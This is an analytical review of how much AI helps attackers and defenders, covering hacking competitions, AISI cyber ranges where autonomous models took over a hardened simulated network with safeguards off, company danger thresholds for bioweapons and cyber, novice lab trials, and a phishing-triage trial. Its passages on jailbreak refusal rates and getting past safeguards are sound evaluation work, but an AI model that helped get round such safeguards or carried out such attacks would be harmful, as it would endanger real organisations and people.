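The ranking reverses when gains are measured by speed. Elite teams with AI completed challenges 312% faster than elite teams without it, while lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams. The often-quoted figure that elite teams produce 4.1 times as much with AI is probably based on this speed result, since 312% faster is about 4.1 times as fast. It is unlikely to mean that they solved 4.1 times as many challenges if the top teams' solve rate rose by a factor of only 1.7.

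The vendor has a commercial interest, and the comparison may also be biased because teams chose whether to compete with agents. The 120 that did may have been richer, keener or more skilled than the 958 that did not, and the figures don't separate those advantages from the effect of the AI.

How Hack The Box ranks teams may be a worse problem. Its tiers appear to follow the leaderboard, and AI affects a team's place on the leaderboard. If agents worked well for some teams and badly for others purely by luck, the lucky teams would rise to the top and the unlucky ones would sink. Comparing teams of the same rank would then link AI to great speed at the top and wasted time at the bottom, even though skill had nothing to do with it. A fair comparison would sort teams by their results in an earlier contest without AI. The elite figures may also come from very few teams, since the top 5% of 120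 is six.

### What could produce opposite results?

| Study | Who counted as skilled | Kind of AI | Less skilled people | More skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Technical participants, some with a security background | Chatbots | 18 points on the easiest chain; 2.2 times as fast | 5 points; 1.4 times as fast |
| EURECOM | Self-described experts | Assistant built into reverse-engineering software | 98% faster understanding | No significant change |
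| Hack The Box | Teams high on the leaderboard | Agents | Solved more, but 12.5% slower | 1.7 times the solve rate; 312% faster |

Some of the disagreement may come from flaws in the competition data. But there are also good reasons why novices might gain more from some tools and skilled people more from others.

A chatbot mostly supplies knowledge, such as what a term means, which step comes next and why the last command failed, most of which an expert already has. An agent does the work itself, but its user has to set a sensible goal, notice when it is going in circles and stop it. Hack The Box says its weaker teams often got stuck in unproductive loops for lack of oversight. A novice may therefore benefit from a chatbot's explanations but lose hours to an agent that a professional would have stopped within minutes.

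The advantage from AI also depends on how difficult the task is. In the competition, the advantage of teams with AI peaked at 3.89 times on medium challenges and fell to 2.97 times on hard ones, and there were three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved. In RAND's results, the gap between the tiers comes only from the easiest chain.

How much an operator's skill matters also depends on how reliable the agent is. Let *a* be the chance that the agent finishes the task alone, and *r* the chance that the operator rescues a run that would otherwise fail. The chance of success is then

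*P* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*

Suppose a novice can rescue 5% of an agent's failed runs and an expert can rescue 50%. If the agent succeeds alone 30% of the time, the novice succeeds about 34% of the time and the expert 65%. If the agent succeeds alone 95% of the time, the figures are about 95% and 98%. The user's skill therefore matters much less when the agent is reliable. If this is right, an elite advantage like the one Hack The Box reported would shrink as agents improved, at least on tasks of the same difficulty.

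### The same challenges with an agent

A re-test of RAND's challenges, published in June 2026, provided an example of a reliable agent. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. Each challenge it solved took under an hour, and together they cost less than $20. They included the chains that almost no participant had completed in eight hours with a chatbot from August 2025. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only to get round frozen processes.

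RAND's researchers, rather than volunteers, typed the prompts in the re-test. A real novice might have trouble installing the software or recognising a frozen process, though RAND thinks this barrier is falling fast, partly because a chatbot can help with the installation. In one case a model also found another model's earlier progress and used it to save time and money, so that run did not start from the same point as the human attempts. The tests also had no active defenders, which Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include. Despite these problems, it is still reasonable to believe RAND's conclusion that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do these tasks, because the method solved every challenge at such a low price.

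Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time no matter who uses it. If novices succeed 2% of the time without it, technical people 10% and professionals 80%, their uplifts, measured as differences, are 93, 85 and 15 points. Novices gain the most only because they had the lowest success rate without the agent. These uplifts don't measure how different people use AI, and could be calculated from the agent's success rate and each group's unaided rate without giving any of these people the agent. They also don't show which group is the most dangerous, since all three succeed 95% of the time with the agent.

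The natural next step is to leave out the human operator and treat the agent as the reference actor. Researchers give the agent a goal, a budget and a starting position, then see how far it gets alone. The result applies to anyone who can obtain the agent and pay for it. The useful questions are then how much expert labour the agent replaces, how much a successful attack costs and who has access to the agent.

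People still have to choose a victim and turn access into money or intelligence, and a hacking challenge tests neither. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, insider threats and operations that affect physical equipment. Mostly states and well-established criminals have these capabilities, so the skill gap may reopen in those areas even if it has closed for the tasks in RAND's trial.

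### Measuring an agent in experts' time

AISI uses time horizons to measure how much expert labour an agent can replace. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in spring 2026, the reliability is usually 80%. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

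To get such a number, AISI assigns an expert time to each of a set of self-contained hacking tasks. It then runs a model on all of them and uses its successes and failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%. Every model gets 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) per task. AISI deliberately keeps this limit low because, without it, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

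In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate, measured from late 2024, was 4.7 months. At that rate, horizons would take about 26 months to grow from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the set. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview a little over six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Six tasks are weak evidence for a trend, and AISI had few human completion times for them, but the test is clearly now too easy for these models.

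This yardstick still relies on a human reference actor, the expert. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. If its experts had been twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long. The doubling time would stay the same, though, because halving every point on an exponential curve doesn't change its growth rate. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, as long as the experts were too fast or too slow by about the same factor on short and long tasks.

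The time an expert needs for a task is also a poor guide to how much time an agent saves a novice. An expert might finish one of RAND's harder chains in an afternoon, but most of the novices would probably have failed even with a month. The agent lets them complete a task they otherwise couldn't, and that gain can't be measured in hours.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

Single tasks leave out much of the difficulty of a real attack, where each step has to lead to the next. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must get through from start to finish.

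| Simulated network | What it involves | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company | Spring 2026: Mythos Preview 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Seven-step attack on an industrial control system | Spring 2026: Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Attack on a hardened company network with no planted weakness | November 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

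According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, whose network has around 20 machines.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* suggests that money can partly take the place of skill. It compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the first two ranges, giving them different amounts of computing. Each tenfold increase in computing produced roughly the same amount of extra progress, with no sign of levelling off. Two people with the same model and the same lack of expertise could therefore get different distances into a network because one can spend $1,000 and the other $10. A trial that gives everyone the same chatbot subscription would not measure this difference.

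Zero Energy is the hardest of the three ranges. AISI announced the result on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike in the earlier ranges, AISI left no weak route for the models to find. The models had no login credentials or human help, and their goal was to gain administrator control of the company's research systems.

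OpenAI's two Astra models succeeded in all 12 runs that finished. Their true success rate could still be as low as about 78%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, had failed every time. The successful models also formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This is much closer to what people mean by expertise than running known attacks quickly, and the operator did not have to supply it.

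The runs cost little. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to figures from AISI's technical report given in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A consultant who charges $100 an hour would bill $168 for an hour and forty minutes. RAND's scale allows an operation in OC1, the amateur tier, up to $1,000, enough for almost six median GPT-6.2 Astra runs.

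GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both always succeed, so they differ only in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra is about 2.8 times as fast and costs about 40% as much. A researcher who counted only completed attacks would find no uplift from switching to the newer model. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the tool baseline, the same researcher would find an uplift of 100 points.

### How much the Zero Energy result applies to real attacks

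As Zorz points out, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the result covers only the agent working alone. It also includes no human score for comparison. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects to some news coverage that compared the model's five hours with AISI's five months, because the model was attacking the network and AISI was building it. Measuring what the models add to a skilled team would require having such a team attack Zero Energy with and without them.

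Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a well-run company. No security team watched the network or responded to alerts. A built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. This extra access weakens the result as evidence about breaking in from outside more than as evidence about moving through a network afterwards.

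Other conditions could have made the task easier or harder. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems, so a model had less to search but also fewer mistakes to exploit. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since better software around the model, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results. If human steering does help, operators' skill still matters, but on targets harder than Zero Energy.

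The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which Peter Haigh wrote on the day of AISI's announcement, applies the result to real organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes its main judgements. The NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British enterprise networks, particularly those that do not meet official security standards. It says defenders could probably detect such attacks, and the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It also thinks any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

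This seems about right given the evidence. The models did well against a network stronger than many real ones, but nobody was defending it. Real attacks also lag behind the tests. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said in November that software makers were finding far more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in their exploitation.

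### Who can get such an agent?

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for all of these Zero Energy runs, and it stresses that the results do not reflect public use. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, before its release, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards. According to Thesis9, only approved security users can get the more permissive version, and OpenAI still monitors them. A novice with $168 therefore cannot simply buy the performance AISI measured.

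The harder the safeguards are to get around, the more they reduce a novice's uplift. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 26 for a 90% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra, compared with five for the older model. But attempts are not independent, because a trick that works once may keep working, and OpenAI sets stricter limits on accounts it considers risky and looks for suspicious patterns across conversations. A complete attack also requires the model's cooperation for many hours, so a single answer is of little use.

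Getting past safeguards is itself a skill, and patient or well-resourced attackers are probably better at it. So the difference between novices and professionals may return, even for tasks the agent can do without help, because a professional who has got past the safeguards can use the model in ways that are still blocked for a novice.

That difference would disappear if both could download an equally capable model. An open-weight model's parameters are public, so anyone can run and modify it, and its developer cannot enforce refusals or vet users. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. If the newer gap holds, a downloadable equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra will appear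 between about March and June 2027. The NCSC also expects open models to reach comparable capability during 2027. Open models could take longer to catch up on complete attacks, because those AISI tested were further behind on simulated networks than on single tasks.

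## Should danger thresholds be set on novices or on experts?

AI companies publish danger thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. For biological weapons, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all base their first threshold on how much a model helps people with little training or little money. For cyberattacks, none of the three names a human attacker.

### The actors behind the thresholds

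OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it meaningfully helps "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. At Critical, it would also halt development until it has worked out which safeguards are good enough.

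The High threshold compares the novice with someone who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The threshold appears to still be in force in late 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach, and it applied the framework to a new model in August and September. OpenAI focused on novices deliberately. Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High, and that its concern was "novice uplift".

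Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, also has two biological and chemical thresholds. The first covers significant help to individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a known type of weapon. The second covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Its reference actor is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. A model crosses this threshold if such a team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

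Anthropic has changed the more skilled actor in its thresholds several times. In March 2025 it added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2026 it revised the threshold for new weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of companies' terms, records that the earlier wording covered assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires the model to substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it looks like a higher bar, since a model could help a team a great deal without being able to replace such a specialist.

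Google defines its reference actor by money. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets a critical level for models that give "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. A biologist with a PhD and a small budget would count as such an actor but might not be a novice under OpenAI's definition. In July 2026, a Google DeepMind vice president told Axios (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026) that Google's models had not yet reached the critical level.

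The choice of actor also affects how much security Google recommends for such a model. It recommends that developers use fairly modest security, partly because the actors who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it as an OC3 group might.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices making known threats | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts making new threats, or no human at all | Not specified |
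| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not specified |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team with trained scientists | Best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, critical level | Low- to medium-resourced actors | No generative AI |

### Cyber thresholds without a human attacker

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what the model can automate. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or can carry out new kinds of attack when given a high-level goal. Google's threshold is whether a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm, and it doesn't specify whom the model helps. Anthropic has no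 cyber threshold in its table.

Leaving out the human makes a threshold much quicker to test. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Less than four weeks later it released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that this was the company's first model to reach Critical. A trial with volunteers would probably have taken longer.

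This kind of threshold makes sense for agents that can finish an attack alone. It could miss a model that cannot do this but greatly helps a criminal group with one difficult step. Leaving the person out of the threshold is harder in biology, where somebody usually still has to do the laboratory work.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose novices succeed at a task 5% of the time with 2021 tools, and each new generation of AI adds five percentage points.

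| Generation of AI (invented) | Success rate | Uplift over 2021 tools | Uplift over the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Second | 15% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Third | 20% | 15 points | 5 points |
| Fourth | 25% | 20 points | 5 points |

A company that requires safeguards at 10 points of uplift would apply them to the second generation if it used the fixed baseline. With the moving baseline, it would never apply them, even though novices end up five times as likely to succeed as in 2021. So a company using a moving baseline can miss a large danger that builds up in small steps.

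A fixed baseline has the opposite problem. Once AI in general has crossed the threshold, nearly every later model will cross it too, including a mediocre one that adds nothing to what novices can already get elsewhere. The result is then little help in judging whether a particular release matters.

Google uses both kinds of baseline. It measures the threshold against a world without generative AI, but considers what other public models can do when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If those models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, Google's own release probably adds little risk. This is reasonable for one release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one decides what the others may release. Anthropic similarly warns that developers with the weakest protections could set the pace.

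A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it gives a non-expert material uplift "beyond what is available through public tools or research" (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*). This baseline rises every year, since public tools now include very capable chatbots. But when Gupta and colleagues tested an Amazon model, they gave the comparison group only a conventional search engine, which is closer to Google's baseline than to the wording of Amazon's.

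Fixed baselines also become harder to recreate. Researchers have to block or avoid the AI answers that search engines now show, and they cannot easily remove AI-written pages from the web or make participants forget what they have learned from chatbots. A control group in 2026 therefore probably does somewhat better than the same people would have done in 2021, which makes uplift over the 2021 baseline look smaller than it is.

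### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues at Active Site, an American research organisation, ran the largest public test of novices doing biological laboratory work. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group to finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, so the forecasters overestimated both groups and wrongly expected the AI group to do better.

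The participants used leading models from mid-2025 over 39 four-hour sessions. The safety classifiers were switched off, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result. The small number of successes is a better explanation. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI had at least tripled the success rate, to about 20%.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and a reduction in success, although the model put the chance of a benefit at about 85%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Confirming a 1.42-fold gain directly on the core tasks would take around 2,400 people.

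AI seems to have helped people get further even when they didn't finish. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. On growing cells, one of the easier tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the control group, of whom 55.3% succeeded. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions.

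Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Over the weeks, those with AI came to believe it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Novices answering questions at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Researchers from Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

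The study had two parts. In the first, ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI and not having it. In the second, another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without AI. The results on the written questions therefore come from many answers but only ten people. Some of the ten may have been unusually good at using chatbots, since some participants in the study had experience testing AI models.

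Four of the eight problem sets also had scores from experts who could use the internet but not AI. Novices with AI outscored these experts on three of the four. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices may have taken longer. The result also doesn't show that novices gain more from AI than experts do, because the experts didn't use AI and might have outscored the novices if they'd had the same models.

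The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not getting the best out of them. Experts would presumably get more, although the study did not include a test of this. Safeguards did not hinder participants much, as 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse.

### A small pilot and a large planning study

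A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory was too small to establish whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to complete a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the AI group and one of the internet-only group finished. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

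The pilot is more useful as a lesson in study design. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy, since most of the control group eventually completed it. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, which probably helped the control group more because its members had nobody else to ask. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could use video repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

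A later study by Gupta and colleagues had many more participants but no laboratory work. In it, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for one of the four kinds of CBRN weapon, with or without an unreleased Amazon model. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scoring range, both for people who planned with AI from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan.

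Only the radiological plans met the full standard, and Amazon found that the model no longer exceeded the threshold after it added safeguards. Biology showed the least uplift of the four domains, and none of it was material. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as at least expert-level in 19% of the biological cases, above the study's 10% threshold for that measure. So a model can explain biology like an expert without making a novice's whole plan much better.

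### Why the biology results disagree

| Study | What people did | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems on a computer | – | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Three days of laboratory work, up to two attempts | 3 of 5 finished | 4 of 5 finished |
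| Gupta and colleagues | Written biological attack plans | – | No material uplift |

Most of the gap between the first two studies probably comes from the difference between answering a question and carrying out an experiment. A novice can copy a correct answer from a model, but in a laboratory the novice also has to notice when something looks wrong, handle equipment properly and complete a sequence of tasks.

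The models also made more serious mistakes in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks. People with AI asked for materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. This weakness may not last, because it is a failure of knowledge and reasoning, and models have improved quickly at both since mid-2025. Physical skill may improve more slowly.

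Neither explanation accounts for the planning study, which was also done on a computer. Its result is probably due to its stricter standard of success. Gupta and colleagues required two separate comparisons to show a large and significant improvement, while Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers. A plan also has many parts, and help with some of them may do little for the rest. The graders could only estimate whether a plan would work, so even the stricter test is quite far from a real attack.

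None of these trials shows how much late-2026 models help novices in a laboratory. The two laboratory studies used models that are now more than a year old, so their modest results are weak evidence that novices gain little from today's models.

### Would experts gain first?

Critics argue that novice trials warn too late. Experts know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so they should benefit from a new model well before a novice does. A company that waits for a novice to succeed in a trial might by then have been helping more dangerous people for years. The critics add that past attackers were often trained. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

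The historical cases are weaker evidence than they look. Before AI, only trained people could make much progress toward an attack, so the record is better evidence of who could attack than of who wanted to. If AI helps untrained people, future attackers may differ from past ones.

The claim about timing is stronger, but it applies best to people with some expertise. A specialist who can already do everything needed gains little from AI. Someone who has most of the skills but lacks an important one can succeed as soon as AI provides it, while a novice has to wait until AI can provide all the skills they lack.

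Suppose, as a simple invented model, that a project needs five abilities and AI can supply any missing one with probability *a*. A trained person who lacks one ability succeeds with probability *a*, and a novice who lacks all five succeeds with probability *a*⁵. When *a* is 0.5, the trained person succeeds half the time and the novice 3% of the time. The novice does not reach 50% until *a* is about 0.87. The trained person's success therefore gives as much warning as the time AI takes to improve from 0.5 to 0.87, which might be years or only months.

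### Are there enough novices to matter more?

The main argument for setting thresholds on novices is that there are far more of them. In an online discussion of the Active Site trial, one commenter supposed that one person in a million would want to kill millions of people. That rate gives 300 would-be attackers among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 with biology PhDs.

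On these figures, AI adds as much harm through experts as through novices only if it increases each willing expert's expected damage by 1,500 times as much as each willing novice's. Assuming a successful attack does the same damage either way, a rise of 15 percentage points in each willing expert's chance of success adds as much harm as a rise of 0.01 points in each willing novice's, which is too small for any feasible trial to detect.

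The argument seems right that numbers matter, but it rests on the assumption that PhDs are the only alternative to novices. Suppose three million people, another invented figure, have enough training that they lack only one of the five abilities. Three of them would be willing to attack, compared with roughly 300 novices. With these figures, the model of missing abilities gives the following expected number of extra successes if everyone willing makes one attempt.

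| Chance that AI supplies a missing ability | 3 trained attackers | 300 novices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 177 |

Trained people add more at first, and novices overtake them when *a* reaches about 0.32. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about different stages of AI progress.

More worryingly, a novice trial may detect even the danger from novices too late. When novices begin to add more harm than trained attackers, each novice succeeds only 0.3% of the time, so a trial with 77 novices in its AI group would probably record no successes. If nobody in the control group succeeded, the AI group would need five successes for a statistically significant result. That becomes likely only when *a* is nearly 0.6, and by then novices add about eleven times as much harm as the trained attackers.

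This result depends heavily on access to a laboratory. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped one, which a real novice would have to find or build. If all the trained people could do that but only one willing novice in a hundred could, there would be three novices and three trained attackers. The trained attackers would then stay ahead until AI became perfectly reliable. The dispute therefore depends partly on how many untrained people could get access to a laboratory, which none of these trials measured.

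### Comparing each expert with themselves

There seems to be no published trial of how much AI helps biology experts in the laboratory. The closest evidence is SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which found "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks" (tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses). It also found that human input was still necessary because the model's judgement was limited. This supports the view that experts already benefit, but doesn't show how much.

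Experts vary so much that a small trial could easily end up with two unequal groups. A researcher three years out of a PhD and a professor with twenty years in virology both count as experts.

One proposed solution is a crossover trial, which compares each expert with themselves, as the reverse-engineering study of 48 people did. Each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it. Half start with AI and half start without, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. Researchers could also group the experts by experience and report, for example, how much time AI saves those who finished their PhDs two to five years ago.

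A crossover trial needs only (1 − *ρ*)/2 times as many people as a trial with two separate groups, where *ρ* is the correlation between people's scores on the two tasks. With a correlation of 0.8, that is a tenth, so 20 experts would give as precise an estimate as 200. Critics of the proposal have pointed out that simple randomisation also works if researchers can recruit enough experts, perhaps 100, but a two-group trial of that size could reliably detect only effects of more than about half a standard deviation.

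Gupta and colleagues used part of this design with non-experts. One group planned without AI on the first day and revised the same plan with AI on the second. Everyone in that group worked in the same order, and no group got a second day without AI, so any improvement could have come from the extra day. The extra day would tend to exaggerate the uplift from revising with AI, so it probably doesn't explain why the biological plans showed no material uplift.

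A proper crossover trial has problems too. Two laboratory tasks are rarely equally difficult, and participants who use AI first may learn something that helps them later without it. Experts may also finish nearly every task both with and without AI, in which case researchers would have to measure time, cost or quality instead. And if each expert's tasks fall within their own specialty, the trial will miss the people who matter most in the model above, who are competent but have a gap in their expertise. Giving experts tasks just outside their field would be better.

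### The case that falls between the thresholds

The two-level thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic don't clearly cover a trained person who uses AI to make a known weapon. Their lower levels cover novices making *known* weapons, and their upper levels cover experts or well-resourced teams making *new* ones. OpenAI's phrase "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" could include PhDs, but the word "novice" suggests otherwise. Google's definition by resources handles this case better, since it would include a trained biologist with little money.

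The gap matters less once a company has put safeguards on a model, because the safeguards restrict trained users as well as novices. Companies have also sometimes added protections before seeing a novice succeed in a laboratory. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections partly because its own trials had shown notable uplift for novices on acquiring biological weapons.

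But the gap matters for a model just short of the novice threshold, because people with partial expertise would benefit before novices do. For known weapons, it would be safer to base the threshold on a trained person with one or two important gaps in expertise, working alone or in a small team. Novice trials would still help estimate how many more people could become dangerous, but a company should not need a positive result from one before it acts.

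## How much does AI help defenders, and which defenders?

AI makes individual security staff faster and usually more accurate, at least on the tasks that companies have chosen to test. It is much less clear how much safer this makes their employers. Microsoft ran most of the trials of its own products, and a vendor can choose tasks that its tool is good at.

### A phishing trial in which the filter did most of the work

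When employees report suspicious emails, someone in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks, has to separate the phishing from the junk. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that does a first sort. The participants were 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft, who each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Bono randomly assigned them to three groups:

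- 52 analysts worked through a randomly ordered queue without AI.
- 56 had a queue with the emails the agent had flagged as malicious at the front, and they saw its verdicts and reasons.
- 59 had the same ordering but did not know that AI was involved.

Analysts with the agent would have caught up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if they had seen only the emails it flagged. Bono calculated this figure from a trial in which they reviewed the whole queue. Microsoft's product does filter the queue this way, closing any report that the agent considers harmless before an analyst sees it. Using the trial's third group, Bono attributed about 83% of the gain to the filtering and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

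The uplift therefore depends heavily on what share of a company's email is harmless. If every email took equally long to judge, a perfect filter would multiply the number of malicious emails caught per minute by 1/*b*, where *b* is the malicious share. Microsoft's sample had 11 malicious emails out of 93, which gives a factor of about 8.5. With 30% malicious emails, the factor would be 3.3. Bono's estimates are 6.5 for the sample and 2.0 to 2.6 at 30%. The control group had no filter, so a company that already has a decent one would presumably gain less.

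The figure of 6.5 also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the 93 emails, but in Microsoft's larger internal tests its precision (the share of flagged emails that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious emails that it flags) were both about 80%. At that accuracy the factor falls to 5.0, or to 3.1 if 20% of the emails are malicious. For a company that receives mail like Microsoft's, 5.0 is probably the best estimate.

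The trial's other headline, a 77% improvement in verdict accuracy, has the same problem. It refers to the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

With a perfect agent, F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.93. With an 80% agent, it rose to 0.77, a 48% improvement that came from fewer false alarms. Recall was 0.79 without the agent and 0.70 with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. So a realistic agent saves analysts a lot of time, but there is no good evidence that it helps them catch a larger share of attacks.

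Bono also planted malicious emails that the agent appeared to have cleared. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of these, compared with 17% in the control group. Bono concludes that people might as well skip the emails the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it anyway. That makes sense as a way to save time, but it also means that if an attacker learns to write emails that fool the agent, no one will review them. The trial had no attackers who adapted to the agent.

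### Faster investigations of alerts

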